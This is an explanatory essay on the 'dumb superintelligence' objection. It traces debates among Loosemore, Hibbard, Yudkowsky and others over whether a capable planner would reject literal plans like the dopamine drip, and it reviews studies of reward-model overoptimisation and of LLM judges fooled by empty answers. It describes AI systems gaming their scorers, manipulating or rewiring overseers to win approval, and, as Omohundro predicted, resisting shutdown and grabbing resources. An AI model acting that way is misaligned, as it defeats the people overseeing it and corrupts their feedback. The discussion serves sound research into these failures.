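# The "dumb superintelligence" objection: would a capable planner reject an absurd plan before carrying it out?

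## The objection, and the parts of a planner it depends on

The "dumb superintelligence" objection responds to a common scenario in writing about the risks of artificial intelligence. People build a machine far more capable than themselves and tell it to make everyone happy, and it puts the whole population on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. The objection is that a machine clever enough to do this to people who resist would know that nobody meant this by "happy", and so would not do it.

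The objection takes its name from a 2012 article by Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) took the drip example from a magazine piece by Gary Marcus and called the entire class of such scenarios logically incoherent. His full argument depends on a contradiction he sees inside the machine, but the objection itself is simpler, and other people have reached it through different arguments.

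A few terms are needed to state it. The goal statement is the goal as the system receives it, whether in words, in code, as a formula or as a trained scorer. The intended goal is what the people who supplied the statement wanted from it. A literal plan satisfies the goal statement and defeats the intended goal, as the drip does. Background knowledge is everything the system has learned about the world, including what people mean and what they would object to. The objection then has four steps:

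1. A system able to overpower humanity must have broad and accurate knowledge of the world.
2. That knowledge covers what the words of its goal statement mean to people.
3. The system would therefore register that a literal plan conflicts with what people mean.
4. A system that registers such a conflict does not carry the plan out.

The first two steps are hard to reject. To put billions of unwilling people on a drip, a machine would have to predict what they will say, where they will hide and whom they will call, and it is hard to see how it could do that without knowing what they mean by "happy". Defenders of the catastrophe scenarios mostly accept this. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore on an online forum, attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of such scenarios, the view that the machine would hear the protests,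 update its beliefs and still go ahead with the drip.

The dispute is over step 4. Loosemore presented a longer version of his argument to forum readers in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, and one of them replied with an imaginary program. Its programmers want benevolence, so they write code that maximises a predicate called B001, their best attempt at defining it. The reader wrote that the machine may well work out that B001 is not what people mean by benevolence, but that it will go on maximising B001 because that is what its program does. Loosemore replied that this only repeated the standard argument his essay had set out to refute. They disagreed about how the machine's knowledge would affect what it does, not about how much it knows.

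Step 3 is sometimes disputed too. A machine with a large store of knowledge can hold two conflicting items without ever comparing them. To "register" a conflict, it needs some process that compares the plan with the meaning of the goal statement. It could know a great deal about happiness and dopamine and never make that comparison.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, independently described the same puzzle but drew a different conclusion from it. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012) defines the "singularity paradox" as follows: "Superintelligent machines are feared to be too dumb to possess commonsense." His example is an order to "make all people happy". Any human would think of health, wealth, talent and loving relationships. A machine might instead arrive at forced lobotomies, plastic surgery that fixes a permanent smile on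 every face, a daily cocktail of cocaine and ecstasy, or killing everyone, since if no people exist, it is trivially true that all people are happy. Yampolskiy wrote that the machine would choose among such methods only by which is fastest or cheapest.

Loosemore dismisses the scenarios because of this oddity, but Yampolskiy treats it as a description of the danger and reviews proposed remedies, from legal limits on computing power to sealed hardware. His phrase "too dumb to possess commonsense" combines two faults that the four steps separate. A machine may lack the knowledge that lobotomy is not happiness, or it may have that knowledge and still choose by speed and cost alone. Which fault it has depends on how it makes its plans.

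### How a planner works

Most of the scenarios assume a fairly traditional machine. Loosemore traces its goal machinery back to means-ends analysis, a planning method that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed around 1960, in which a program compares the present state with the desired one and looks for actions that reduce the difference. The machine has one or more goal statements, a mechanism that breaks a goal statement down into subgoals and actions, which Loosemore calls goal unpacking, and a function that assigns each possible state of the world a number for how preferable it is.

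A household robot, for example, might have the goal statement "keep the kitchen floor free of crumbs", which its designers have coded as the number of crumb-free hours in a day. Its background knowledge covers brooms, doors, bread and the habits of the family it serves. The robot searches for candidate plans, such as sweeping after each meal or locking the kitchen door, and uses its background knowledge to predict the effects of each one. Plan scoring then ranks the candidates, and the robot carries out the one that ranks highest.

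In the textbook version, the score of a plan is its expected utility:

score(p) = Σₛ P(s | p) × U(s)

Here p is a plan, s is a state of the world that might result, and P(s | p) is the probability of that state if the robot follows the plan. U(s) is the value of the state, measured here in crumb-free hours. The sum runs over all the states the robot considers possible. Background knowledge supplies P and the goal statement supplies U. The formula doesn't require P and U to be related in any way beyond being combined in this sum.

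Suppose that sweeping yields 22 crumb-free hours a day. A robot that knows nothing about families will expect 24 from locking the kitchen door, and will lock it. But there is a spare key, and on half of all days somebody uses it to get in and make a sandwich, which reduces that day's total to 18, so the real average is 21. A better-informed robot foresees this and ranks locking the door below sweeping. However, it can use the same knowledge to devise another plan, which is to take the spare key while the family is asleep and then lock the door. If that plan fails on only one day in twenty, its expected score is 0.95 × 24 + 0.05 × 18 = 23.7 hours, so the robot chooses it over sweeping.

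This robot knows that the family will be furious, and it may also know that nobody who asks for a clean kitchen floor wants to lose the kitchen. It uses both facts the way it uses facts about hinges, to predict how many crumbs a plan will leave, and it scores the plan only on that number. When a planner uses knowledge only for prediction, the knowledge can help it rule out literal plans that people would manage to stop, but also help it find literal plans that they wouldn't.

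### Five ways for knowledge to enter

A planner can use background knowledge for four things besides predicting effects, and the robot behaves differently with each.

Knowledge can enter when the system reads the goal statement. Before the search begins, something has to turn the words into a score, and a robot that consults its knowledge of kitchens at this point might count only the hours in which the floor is clean and the family can use the room. Yampolskiy's grimmest example depends on turning "make all people happy" into the test "no living person is unhappy", which an empty planet passes. If the same words become a running total of happiness, an empty planet scores zero, though drugging people may still score very well. Knowledge can help at this stage only if there is something left to interpret. A goal statement that arrives as finished code, like B001, leaves nothing to interpret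 because it already is the score.

A planner can also use background knowledge in the scoring itself. For each candidate plan, the robot would look up what the family would think of it and lower the plan's score accordingly. Stealing the key would lose points because people object to that kind of thing, even if they could do nothing about it. If the deduction were small, though, the plan would still rank first.

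A checking step tests the system's chosen plan before execution and can stop it. For example, the robot might describe its plan to the family and wait for a yes. Loosemore calls this "checking code", a part of the program that compares what the machine is about to do with what its programmers say they intended, and he quotes Yudkowsky calling it "an extremely good idea". Yudkowsky worried that a machine built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found this odd, and asked why a machine that is supposed to check before acting would rewire anyone before checking. The two men seem to have had different machines in mind. If approval is part of the score, the planner can raise its score by manufacturing approval. But when the check stands outside the score and has, as Loosemore puts it, "the last word on any action plans",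 any plan to rewire people has to pass it first. The check can still miss a bad plan if the description it receives is wrong or incomplete.

Finally, the system can revise the goal itself. The robot might conclude from the family's dismay that crumb-free hours were a poor measure of what they wanted, and replace it with a better one. This would be the most thorough fix, but defenders of the scenarios find it the hardest to believe. The forum reader with the B001 program asked why a machine programmed to maximise one thing would modify itself to maximise another. A designer can give it a reason by building in a rule that treats human reactions as evidence about the goal. Without a rule like this, discovering that B001 differs from benevolence would give the machine no reason to change its goal.

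### Separated and shared designs

These entry points suggest a rough division between two kinds of planner. A separated design, such as the crumb-counting robot, stores the goal apart from its background knowledge and does not use that knowledge to revise the goal. A shared design uses the same learned knowledge to interpret the goal, score the plans and predict their effects, so whatever it has learned about families affects every stage.

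Loosemore made a similar distinction in different terms, between a Canonical Logical AI and "swarm relaxation" systems. The knowledge of a Canonical Logical AI consists of discrete symbols with clear meanings, joined by logical rules into statements that carry a degree of truth. Its goal statements take the same form as its factual statements, but a separate management system holds them and works to maximise expected utility. Swarm relaxation systems resemble neural networks. Large numbers of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many as possible of the weak constraints between them. A weak constraint is one that enough other constraints can override. Loosemore expected goals in such a system to work by the same mechanism as thought, so that no single line of code could make the machine put people on a dopamine drip. The plan might fit the constraint that people should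 have pleasure, but it would conflict with thousands of others.

Loosemore argued that the second kind of machine is possible because about seven billion examples already exist, namely human beings, while none of the first kind exist at a human level of ability. This shows that such minds can exist, but it is weaker support for step 4. People quite often see that they are following an instruction in a way its author would hate and follow it anyway, as employees do when they work strictly to rule during a pay dispute. A shared design makes knowledge of the intended goal a factor in choosing a plan, but it doesn't determine how much that factor counts against the others.

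The distinction between separated and shared designs is not the same as the distinction between logic and neural networks. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a planner that is made largely of neural networks but is close to a separated design. LeCun's (2022) slides show a perception module that estimates the state of the world, a world model that predicts future states, an actor that searches for the best sequence of actions, and a cost module that computes the machine's "discomfort". Meta AI describes one component of the cost module, the intrinsic cost, as hard-wired and untrainable. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an outside analysis, reports that every module apart from the actor and the intrinsic cost is a network that learns from data. However much such a machine learned about what people want, its intrinsic cost would stay as the engineers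 wrote it.

Even here the separation is incomplete, because the cost module receives the state of the world as the perception module encodes it, and that encoding is learned. What the machine has learned therefore affects what its fixed cost responds to. Loosemore also came to describe the two kinds of machine as the ends of a continuum, with engineers adding more and more sanity checks until those checks make up all of the system's internal processing.

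A bad outcome alone doesn't show where a machine falls on that continuum. A robot that has locked a family out of their kitchen may never have learned that families cook. It may have learned this but ranked its plans without using it, or used it but given it too little weight. Any literal plan, real or imagined, therefore raises three questions: whether the system had learned that the plan would defeat the intended goal, whether any step of its planning used that knowledge, and whether using it changed the choice.

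## Smiling faces: a goal learned from examples

The designers of the kitchen robot could write its score by hand, as a count of crumb-free hours. Nobody knows how to write a score for happiness that way, so a designer might let a machine learn one from examples. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed this in 2001, and his long argument with Yudkowsky about it contains an early version of the "dumb superintelligence" objection.

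In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) thought that any laws for robots would be ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them. Instead of rules, he wanted to give machines an unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the trained recogniser into a much more complex machine, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not. Hibbard also wanted the machine to predict people's future happiness and to value those predictions. He recognised that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die. He wanted the machine to act like a mother, who values each of her children and puts her effort where it is needed.

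Yudkowsky attacked the idea on a mailing list in May 2003. He wrote that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a recogniser, and that the machine would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people with them. Hibbard (2003) replied the next day that an intelligent mind uses a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its behaviour, and that this model would connect happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that his own model of the world never led him to think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

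The famous version is in Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. He imagines a neural network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, and asks whether it would class a tiny picture of a smiley face with human smiles. If it did, a superintelligence with that network as its goal might tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky calls this a technical failure, meaning that the code runs exactly as written but does not do what its programmers think it does.

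Hibbard's best-known answer came two years before the chapter, in response to a draft that Yudkowsky had circulated for corrections. Hibbard sent his first complaints on 5 June 2006, and the next day Yudkowsky offered to add a footnote linking to a rebuttal. Hibbard set up a web page for the link. There, in *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that the scenario needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy and yet "so unintelligent that it cannot distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face".

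### Telling two things apart and scoring them alike

Yudkowsky (2006) replied to this in an email of 12 June, before the chapter was in print. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley face from a smiling person. Even an ordinary network could do it, since the two images have different pixels. But sorting images into "wanted" and "unwanted" is a different task, because nothing in an image shows which label its owner would give it.

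The machine in the scenario has two learned parts, a recogniser and a world model. Engineers train the recogniser on labelled faces and then freeze it. The world model keeps learning, and by the time the machine is powerful it contains a great deal of knowledge about faces, sculpture and what people would think of a galaxy full of smiley faces. For each candidate plan, the world model predicts what would exist if the machine carried it out, and the recogniser scores the prediction. The world model may correctly represent the objects as tiny sculptures that nobody wants, but this affects the score only if the recogniser's training happened to make it respond to the difference between those sculptures and real faces.

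Suppose the recogniser gives 0.98 to a smiling person and 0.90 to a molecular sculpture of one, and the planner adds up the scores. For the same effort, the machine can make a thousand people smile, for a total of 980, or build a billion sculptures, for a total of 900 million. The recogniser correctly ranks a smiling person above a sculpture, but the planner would still choose the sculptures because it can build so many more of them. To prevent this, the recogniser would have to give a score close to zero to every easily made imitation the machine could ever build.

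Examples alone cannot guarantee that a machine learns the intended goal. *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky's later essay on the same exchange, gives a small example. The training data have three smiles marked as positive, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked as negative. After becoming a superintelligence, the machine encounters galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. One rule that fits all the training data counts the molecular faces as smiles, and another that fits equally well excludes them. Which rule the machine learns depends on how its learning algorithm generalises.

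The number of possible rules is enormous. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 such images, and the number of ways to divide them into positive and negative is 2 raised to that number. Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a story that he said might not be true. Researchers train a network for the US Army to spot camouflaged tanks, and it passes a test on photographs they held back from training. It then fails the Pentagon's tests because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

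Hibbard protested that he had never proposed using a network like the army's. He made a better argument on 15 June, in his last long message of the exchange. People constantly rely on shared classifications, he wrote, and they agree almost unanimously about what is a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. This addresses the army story, because a machine that can ask about new cases does not have to guess from old photographs. But it only works if the machine's reward is agreement with people, and the 2001 design froze the recogniser before the machine became intelligent enough to benefit.

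### How Hibbard changed the proposal

By then Hibbard had given up the frozen recogniser. He quoted to Yudkowsky from his own 2004 paper, which described a two-layer design. One set of learning processes would recognise humans and their happiness, "reinforced by agreement from the currently recognized set of humans". Another would learn how to behave, and its reward would be happiness as defined by the first set. On 7 June 2006 Hibbard wrote that he repudiated the hard-wired version, and he asked Yudkowsky to criticise the newer one.

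Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs. He answered that if human agreement is the reward, the machine can build tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" The new design does fix part of the problem, because people can correct the recogniser when it meets something new. But only corrections from "currently recognized" humans count, and if the recogniser ever accepts a mannequin as a human, the mannequin's agreement becomes training data too. People have to correct the recogniser before the machine can manufacture agreement, and in Yudkowsky's scenario it already can.

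Hibbard changed the design again in *Model-Based Utility Functions* (2012), in response to work on agents that delude themselves by tampering with their own inputs. He proposed that an agent should first infer a model of its environment from its observations and then calculate utility from the model instead of from the observations themselves. An agent that values happy people, as its model represents them, gains nothing by holding a picture of a smile in front of its camera.

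This brings the goal much closer to the machine's background knowledge, but the designers still have to write specifications before the agent has learned its model. The agent then has to find the structures in the model that fit them, and a loose specification of "person" could still match a mannequin. Hibbard also argued in the 2012 paper that, under some usual assumptions, such an agent would not choose to modify its own utility function. In 2006 he had been more hopeful, suggesting that a superintelligence with hard-wired recognition might see that it no longer served people and modify itself.

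### A perfect recogniser of the wrong thing

*Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) returns to the dispute and describes two failures that are easy to confuse. In one, the recogniser accepts things that are not smiling faces. Yudkowsky argued that even a million training examples would not ensure that the simplest boundary around the positive cases excludes every molecular smiley face the machine could engineer. A recogniser that makes one mistake in a million may do very well on the faces it happens to encounter, but a planner that searches for high scores and can engineer new objects will seek out those the recogniser wrongly accepts.

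The other failure would occur even if the machine recognised smiling human faces perfectly. If its goal is smiling human faces, the best plan is to turn all available matter into them. In *Magical Categories*, the machine removes its programmers' faces, wires them into permanent smiles and begins making copies. Better training on faces would not prevent this, because the mistake was using smiles as a stand-in for happiness.

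Hibbard's objection concerns the first failure and has some force, since nobody showed that a very good recogniser would have to accept molecular smiley faces. He also had a partial answer to the second. In his 2001 column he called for predictions of future happiness as well as smiles, and in his message of 7 June he listed six features that a fair scenario should include. For example, the machine would count every dead person as maximally unhappy, give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, and model what makes each person happy in the long term. Yudkowsky dismissed the list too quickly, as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, when several of the features would rule out the plan of copying faces. But they would rule it out because Hibbard thought of them in advance, and he had originally argued that the machine's intelligence would make such precautions unnecessary.

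### Asking the programmers

Yudkowsky argued that people like Hibbard imagine a "ghost in the machine", an agent that already has decent motives, receives its code as a set of instructions, and checks them for mistakes. He had already written in 2006, "The AI *is* the code." If the code rewards molecular smiley faces, there is no separate agent that would object to them.

Loosemore replied that none is needed, because checking code could do the job. His remaining question was why a machine that is supposed to ask its programmers would rewire their brains first.

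In the longer version of his essay, Loosemore suggested on Yudkowsky's behalf that the machine must put efficiency above everything else. He then rejected this answer because a designer could easily give efficiency a lower priority. But the sentence he quotes from Yudkowsky is about satisfaction, not efficiency. In it, Yudkowsky describes a machine whose preferences include maximising the programmers' satisfaction with the code, and says that rewiring their brains might fulfil this preference more completely than any change to the code. Giving efficiency a lower priority would not help with such a machine, and making satisfaction the top priority would give it even more reason to rewire the programmers' brains.

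So Loosemore's question has an answer if approval is part of the score. The programmers would say no if the machine asked them honestly about tiling the galaxy, but yes if it altered them first. If the check is separate from the score and covers every action, including anything the machine does to the programmers, the question has no answer and Loosemore is right. Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to think such a machine would be impossible to build.

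A machine that acts thousands of times a second cannot wait for a person before "every action". Loosemore's checking code starts up only when there is "any hint of a mismatch" between the plan and the programmers' intentions, so something has to detect that hint first. If the detector is another trained recogniser, its boundary may also be wrong in places, and a planner under pressure to get plans through may find those places. Asking a person is also an action, and the machine could word the question in a way that makes approval more likely.

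Yudkowsky compared the checking code to an old programmers' joke, the instruction "Do What I Mean". A real program of that name guessed what users meant by faulty commands. *DWIM*, an entry in a dictionary of hacker slang, describes a user who tried to delete some backup files that turned out not to exist. The program reported that it assumed he meant to delete everything, and started doing so. He stopped it after about half a dozen files. The program had interpreted his goal but had no checking step, and asking him even a one-word question would have saved the files.

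### What happens to real learned scorers

Engineers have since built systems that resemble Hibbard's 2001 proposal quite closely. To train a chatbot, they often collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and train a network called a reward model to predict those judgements. They then freeze the reward model and adjust the chatbot to score well on it. Adjusting the chatbot too far leads to what researchers call overoptimisation, where its score keeps rising while its answers get worse by the standard the reward model was supposed to capture.

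Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have cost far too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

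They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, the researchers measured how far the optimised answers had moved from the original model's answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score, counted from a starting value of zero, closely followed these curves:

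best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α describes how much the first steps of optimisation help, and β describes how quickly the benefit wears off. For best-of-n, both changed with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, the researchers used the same α for every proxy size, and only β changed.

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 (illustrative values, not the paper's), the gold score peaks at 1, when d = 2 and the divergence is 4. The divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 147 answers.

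| Answers sampled (n) | Divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

When the proxy chooses from 22,000 answers instead of only the first 147, its top choice has a higher proxy score but, on average, a lower score from the gold model. The extra search mostly turns up answers that the proxy overrates.

The problem was smaller when proxies were larger or trained on more data. That gives Hibbard some support, since a better recogniser is harder to fool, but making the proxy larger did not remove the problem. Gao and his colleagues also tried a common precaution, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In their experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model.

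The curves show that a frozen scorer can be a good guide to ordinary answers but a poor guide to answers selected for their high scores. The experiment tests only Yudkowsky's first failure. Because the gold model supplies both the training labels and the final verdict, a flaw in its own standard, such as a bias toward flattery, would never appear as a drop in the gold score. The experiment also doesn't show a system that can tell an answer is bad and gives it anyway. Best-of-n sampling picks the answer with the highest score, without using whatever the language model has learned about good answers.

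Later work has tested something like Hibbard's second design, in which the recogniser keeps learning. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi repeatedly collected new preference labels on the current model's answers, retrained the reward model and optimised again. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from one round to the next, though the gains also became smaller. With some ways of starting each new round, the model failed to recover from overoptimisation in an early round. So continued correction helps, as Hibbard expected, but the language model in these experiments had no way to interfere with the labels.

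A scorer can also be a capable language model, with far more background knowledge than a recogniser of smiles. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues studied language models that judge whether an answer matches a reference solution. These judges often accepted answers that contained no solution, such as a single colon or the words "Thought process:". The researchers had noticed the fault when a model in training stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings of this kind, because its judge rewarded them.

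A model that can follow a mathematical solution would presumably answer correctly if someone asked it directly whether a colon solves an equation. If so, the network that gave the verdict had the relevant knowledge, but the verdict did not reflect it. Zhao and colleagues largely fixed the fault by training a new judge on thousands of empty openings labelled as wrong, which they could do because they had already seen the trick.

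## The dopamine drip: Loosemore's argument from contradiction

Loosemore thought that a machine would contradict itself if its decisions ignored what it knew, as those judges' verdicts seem to have done. He thought such a machine could therefore never become capable enough to threaten humanity. His main example was the dopamine drip.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist, introduced the drip in "Moral Machines", published on the *New Yorker*'s website in November 2012. He wrote that an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip", like a genie that grants what people ask for instead of what they want. Loosemore paired this with a passage from the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* by Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded. In Muehlhauser's version, a superintelligence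 with the goal of maximising happiness finds it easier to rewire people's brains to make them happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a utopia for the brains they already have.

Marcus's machine has the goal of pleasure, which a drip might well deliver. Muehlhauser, however, introduced his machine as one "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity". Loosemore accepted this description and argued that the machine sincerely wants to make people happy and sincerely concludes that the jars will do it, while everyone it wants to help is begging it to stop.

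Loosemore developed his answer over three years. "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", the article that gave the objection its name, appeared in 2012 on the website of a think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The symposium paper followed in 2014. The longer essay has two editions, a combative one that the IEET seems to have published in July 2014 and a milder one that Loosemore posted to the forum in May 2015.

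### The contradiction

The simplest reasoning program starts from axioms and adds only what it can prove from them. Engineers have since loosened this scheme, for example by letting programs retract earlier statements or work with probabilities. But Loosemore thought the machines in the catastrophe scenarios kept one feature of the old program: once such a machine reaches a conclusion, it never checks whether its own reasoning has gone wrong. He called this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine built on this assumption can still be uncertain, and may conclude that a plan has only an 80 per cent chance of working, but it can't treat evidence against the plan as a sign that its planner has failed.

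Any machine as intelligent as its makers would know that planners fail, and Loosemore listed some of the reasons it would be aware of. Many of its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, so it could never be sure that it had found a true case of, say, infelicity. New information can overturn its current beliefs, and its probability estimates can be wrong. Engineers may be revising its reasoning methods, with unexpected effects on its conclusions. It also has to cut its searches short, and the answer can depend on where it stops.

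His argument then runs as follows:

1. The machine knows that its reasoning can go wrong.
2. It has overwhelming evidence, including the protests of the people it is about to drug, that the drip plan comes from an error.
3. Its design makes it carry out the plan regardless.
4. It therefore holds both "I know I am fallible" and "I must behave as if I am infallible".
5. A system with such a contradiction at its core cannot be coherent enough to be superintelligent.

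For the last step, Loosemore appealed to something beginning AI students learn, which is that in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. A program that believed a door was both open and not open could prove any other statement, true or false, and would be no use for outwitting anyone. He added that the argument assumed only that the machine was consistent, so his opponents could not accuse him of expecting it to share human values.

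But the two sentences in step 4 do not contradict each other. "I am fallible" is a statement that is either true or false, while "I must behave as if I am infallible" is a rule about what to do. Suppose a factory robot has a rule to stop whenever a certain sensor trips. It will still stop even if it learns that the sensor is faulty. The robot behaves foolishly, but it believes nothing false, so there is no contradiction to spread through the rest of its knowledge.

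Loosemore replied in the forum discussion that the machine acts as though it believes its planner is always right, and that this is a belief, even if only an implicit one. But the same behaviour would also fit a machine that believes its planner is often wrong about the world and believes, correctly, that the drip will score well.

Much of the argument depends on what "error" means in step 2. Loosemore imagined the programmers reasoning with the Maverick Nanny, his name for the drip machine. They remind it that its reasoning sometimes leads to conclusions that conflict with the evidence, and say that a design error which makes it act against their intentions is a perfect example. But a conclusion that conflicts with the evidence is the machine's mistake about what will happen, while the design error is the programmers' mistake about what to ask for.

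Suppose the machine scores plans by the pleasure they produce. Ordinary comforts produce 60 units per person, and the drip produces 100 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. If the machine is 90 per cent sure the drip will work, the drip's expected score is 90 and the machine chooses it. If it then reads that brains adapt to constant dopamine and its confidence falls to 50 per cent, the expected score falls to 50 and it chooses ordinary comforts instead. So the machine can take account of its own fallibility, and doing so can even lead it to reject the drip. But the programmers' objection that they never meant this doesn't have to change any of the numbers. The objection may warn the machine of resistance, which it can plan around, but it isn't evidence that the drip produces less pleasure.

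Critics on the forum made the same point in general terms. One suggested that Loosemore was really describing a machine with an infallible goal, since a goal isn't a belief that could turn out to be false. The critic gave two examples. A Nanny that has to bring human brain chemistry as close as possible to a recorded sample will listen to advice on how to do this, but remarks about true happiness are irrelevant to its task. A Nanny that has to do whatever its programmers say will make people happy will change course if it finds that it misunderstood them, but nobody could persuade it to listen to the rest of humanity instead.

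Loosemore's argument is stronger if the machine's goal really is benevolence, as Muehlhauser's wording suggests. Drugging people against their will would then be a mistake by the machine's own standard, and their protests would be evidence of it. One of Loosemore's sharper critics agreed that Muehlhauser should not have used "benevolence" for mere happiness maximisation. Another reader replied that assuming a machine sincerely aims at human happiness takes the difficult part for granted, because nobody knows how to give a machine that goal.

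### The Golem Genie

Loosemore needed to show that his opponents assumed the Doctrine, and his main evidence was a 2012 chapter by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm. They describe a "Golem Genie", named after the clay servant of Jewish folklore, that has two properties, superpower and literalness. Superpower means that it can reshape reality and will reach its goals by efficient methods that defy human expectations, such as filling the universe with trillions of digital minds that each repeat one pleasurable experience. Literalness means that it "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values" and so violates what feels like common sense to people.

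Loosemore wrote in the symposium paper that literalness "looks like" a clear statement of the Doctrine, and in the longer essay he dropped "looks like". He also accused Muehlhauser and Helm of sleight of hand, saying they presented a failure of the machine's reasoning as a valid conclusion that people were too limited to appreciate.

The evidence is weaker than he claimed. Literalness concerns which instructions the genie can take in, and a genie that responds only to precise specifications could still doubt every prediction it makes. The charge of sleight of hand doesn't fit well either, because Muehlhauser and Helm say they expect "unwanted consequences" from the genie, so they aren't praising its judgement. The passage does show that they had in mind a separated design, in which the genie's knowledge of people doesn't change its goal.

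Loosemore extended the charge to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had predicted in 2008 that goal-driven machines would by default resist being switched off and grab resources. Loosemore argued that only a machine bound by the Doctrine could be so fanatical, and that since the Doctrine was incoherent, Omohundro's whole analysis was moot. This doesn't follow. A machine that doubts its own reasoning has another reason to collect resources, because a reserve will help it recover from its mistakes.

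Loosemore also reported a conversation at the symposium in which Omohundro agreed without hesitation that the Doctrine was implicit in the machines he had written about. If Loosemore remembered this correctly, it is better evidence than the Golem Genie. But its value depends on what Omohundro took the Doctrine to mean, which even Loosemore's readers on the forum found hard to settle.

### Overconfident or compelled

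One participant in the forum discussion noticed that Loosemore had described two different machines. The overconfident machine does something foolish because it thinks its conclusion is correct. The compelled machine sees that the plan is foolish but carries it out anyway because its makers built it that way.

Loosemore's texts support both readings. In the symposium paper, the Nanny just answers "I don't care" when the programmers confront it, which fits the compelled machine. In the longer essay, the Nanny adds that its conclusions are correct because of the Doctrine, as an overconfident machine would. The essay describes the machine as treating its conclusions as "sacrosanct".

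When pressed, Loosemore said he saw no substantial difference between the two, but that he had been trying to describe something very close to the compelled machine. He also agreed that MIRI did not expect its imagined machines to believe themselves infallible. He explained that the Doctrine was only a convenient label for behaviour that MIRI did predict, in which the machine pursues a plan despite massive evidence that the plan is inconsistent with the goal statement behind it.

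This answer makes the label fair, but Loosemore can no longer show a contradiction. An overconfident machine contradicts itself, because it has learned that its conclusions are often wrong and yet believes that they must be right. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had instead proposed the compelled machine, which can describe its situation accurately from start to finish.

Loosemore wrote that it was "not at all clear" that a compelled machine could still operate as a successful intelligence. The only human parallel he saw was cognitive dissonance, in which people keep their conflicting beliefs in separate compartments. Employees who work strictly to rule seem a closer match, and they manage perfectly well. Still, his doubt is a prediction about what such a machine could learn to do rather than a charge of logical incoherence, and he had a separate argument for it.

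### The machine's childhood

The longer essay adds an argument missing from the symposium paper. Loosemore asked why anyone would suppose that a machine that ignores an inconvenient truth about the drip had never done so before. "More likely," he wrote, "it spent its entire childhood pulling the same kind of stunt." In that case it could never have learned enough to become superintelligent. He had made a related complaint about the 2012 scenarios, in which the machine fails its test on happiness "like a village idiot" and then passes every test that involves outwitting people.

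This is a good argument against an overconfident machine. One forum reader imagined a machine whose engineers had hard-coded its arithmetic and left a bug in it. Whenever the machine checked a sum, the faulty routine would return the same wrong answer. The reader compared this bug to a faulty goal, but the two faults have very different effects. A machine with bad arithmetic misjudges distances, doses and budgets, so its plans keep failing and it would be unable to take over the world.

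A faulty goal doesn't necessarily make plans fail. Suppose a young drip machine predicts the reading on a pleasure sensor, then gives one volunteer a small dose. If the reading is lower than predicted, the machine learns something about doses. If the reading matches the prediction but the volunteer's family is appalled, the machine learns to predict that reaction too. Both results improve its model of the world, but neither produces a prediction error that would lead it to stop using pleasure as its goal.

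The same kind of feedback does correct subgoals. A machine that collects poppies to produce pleasure will give them up when it finds something that works better, because it can compare how much pleasure each produces. But it has no standard for evaluating the goal of producing pleasure unless its designers supplied one.

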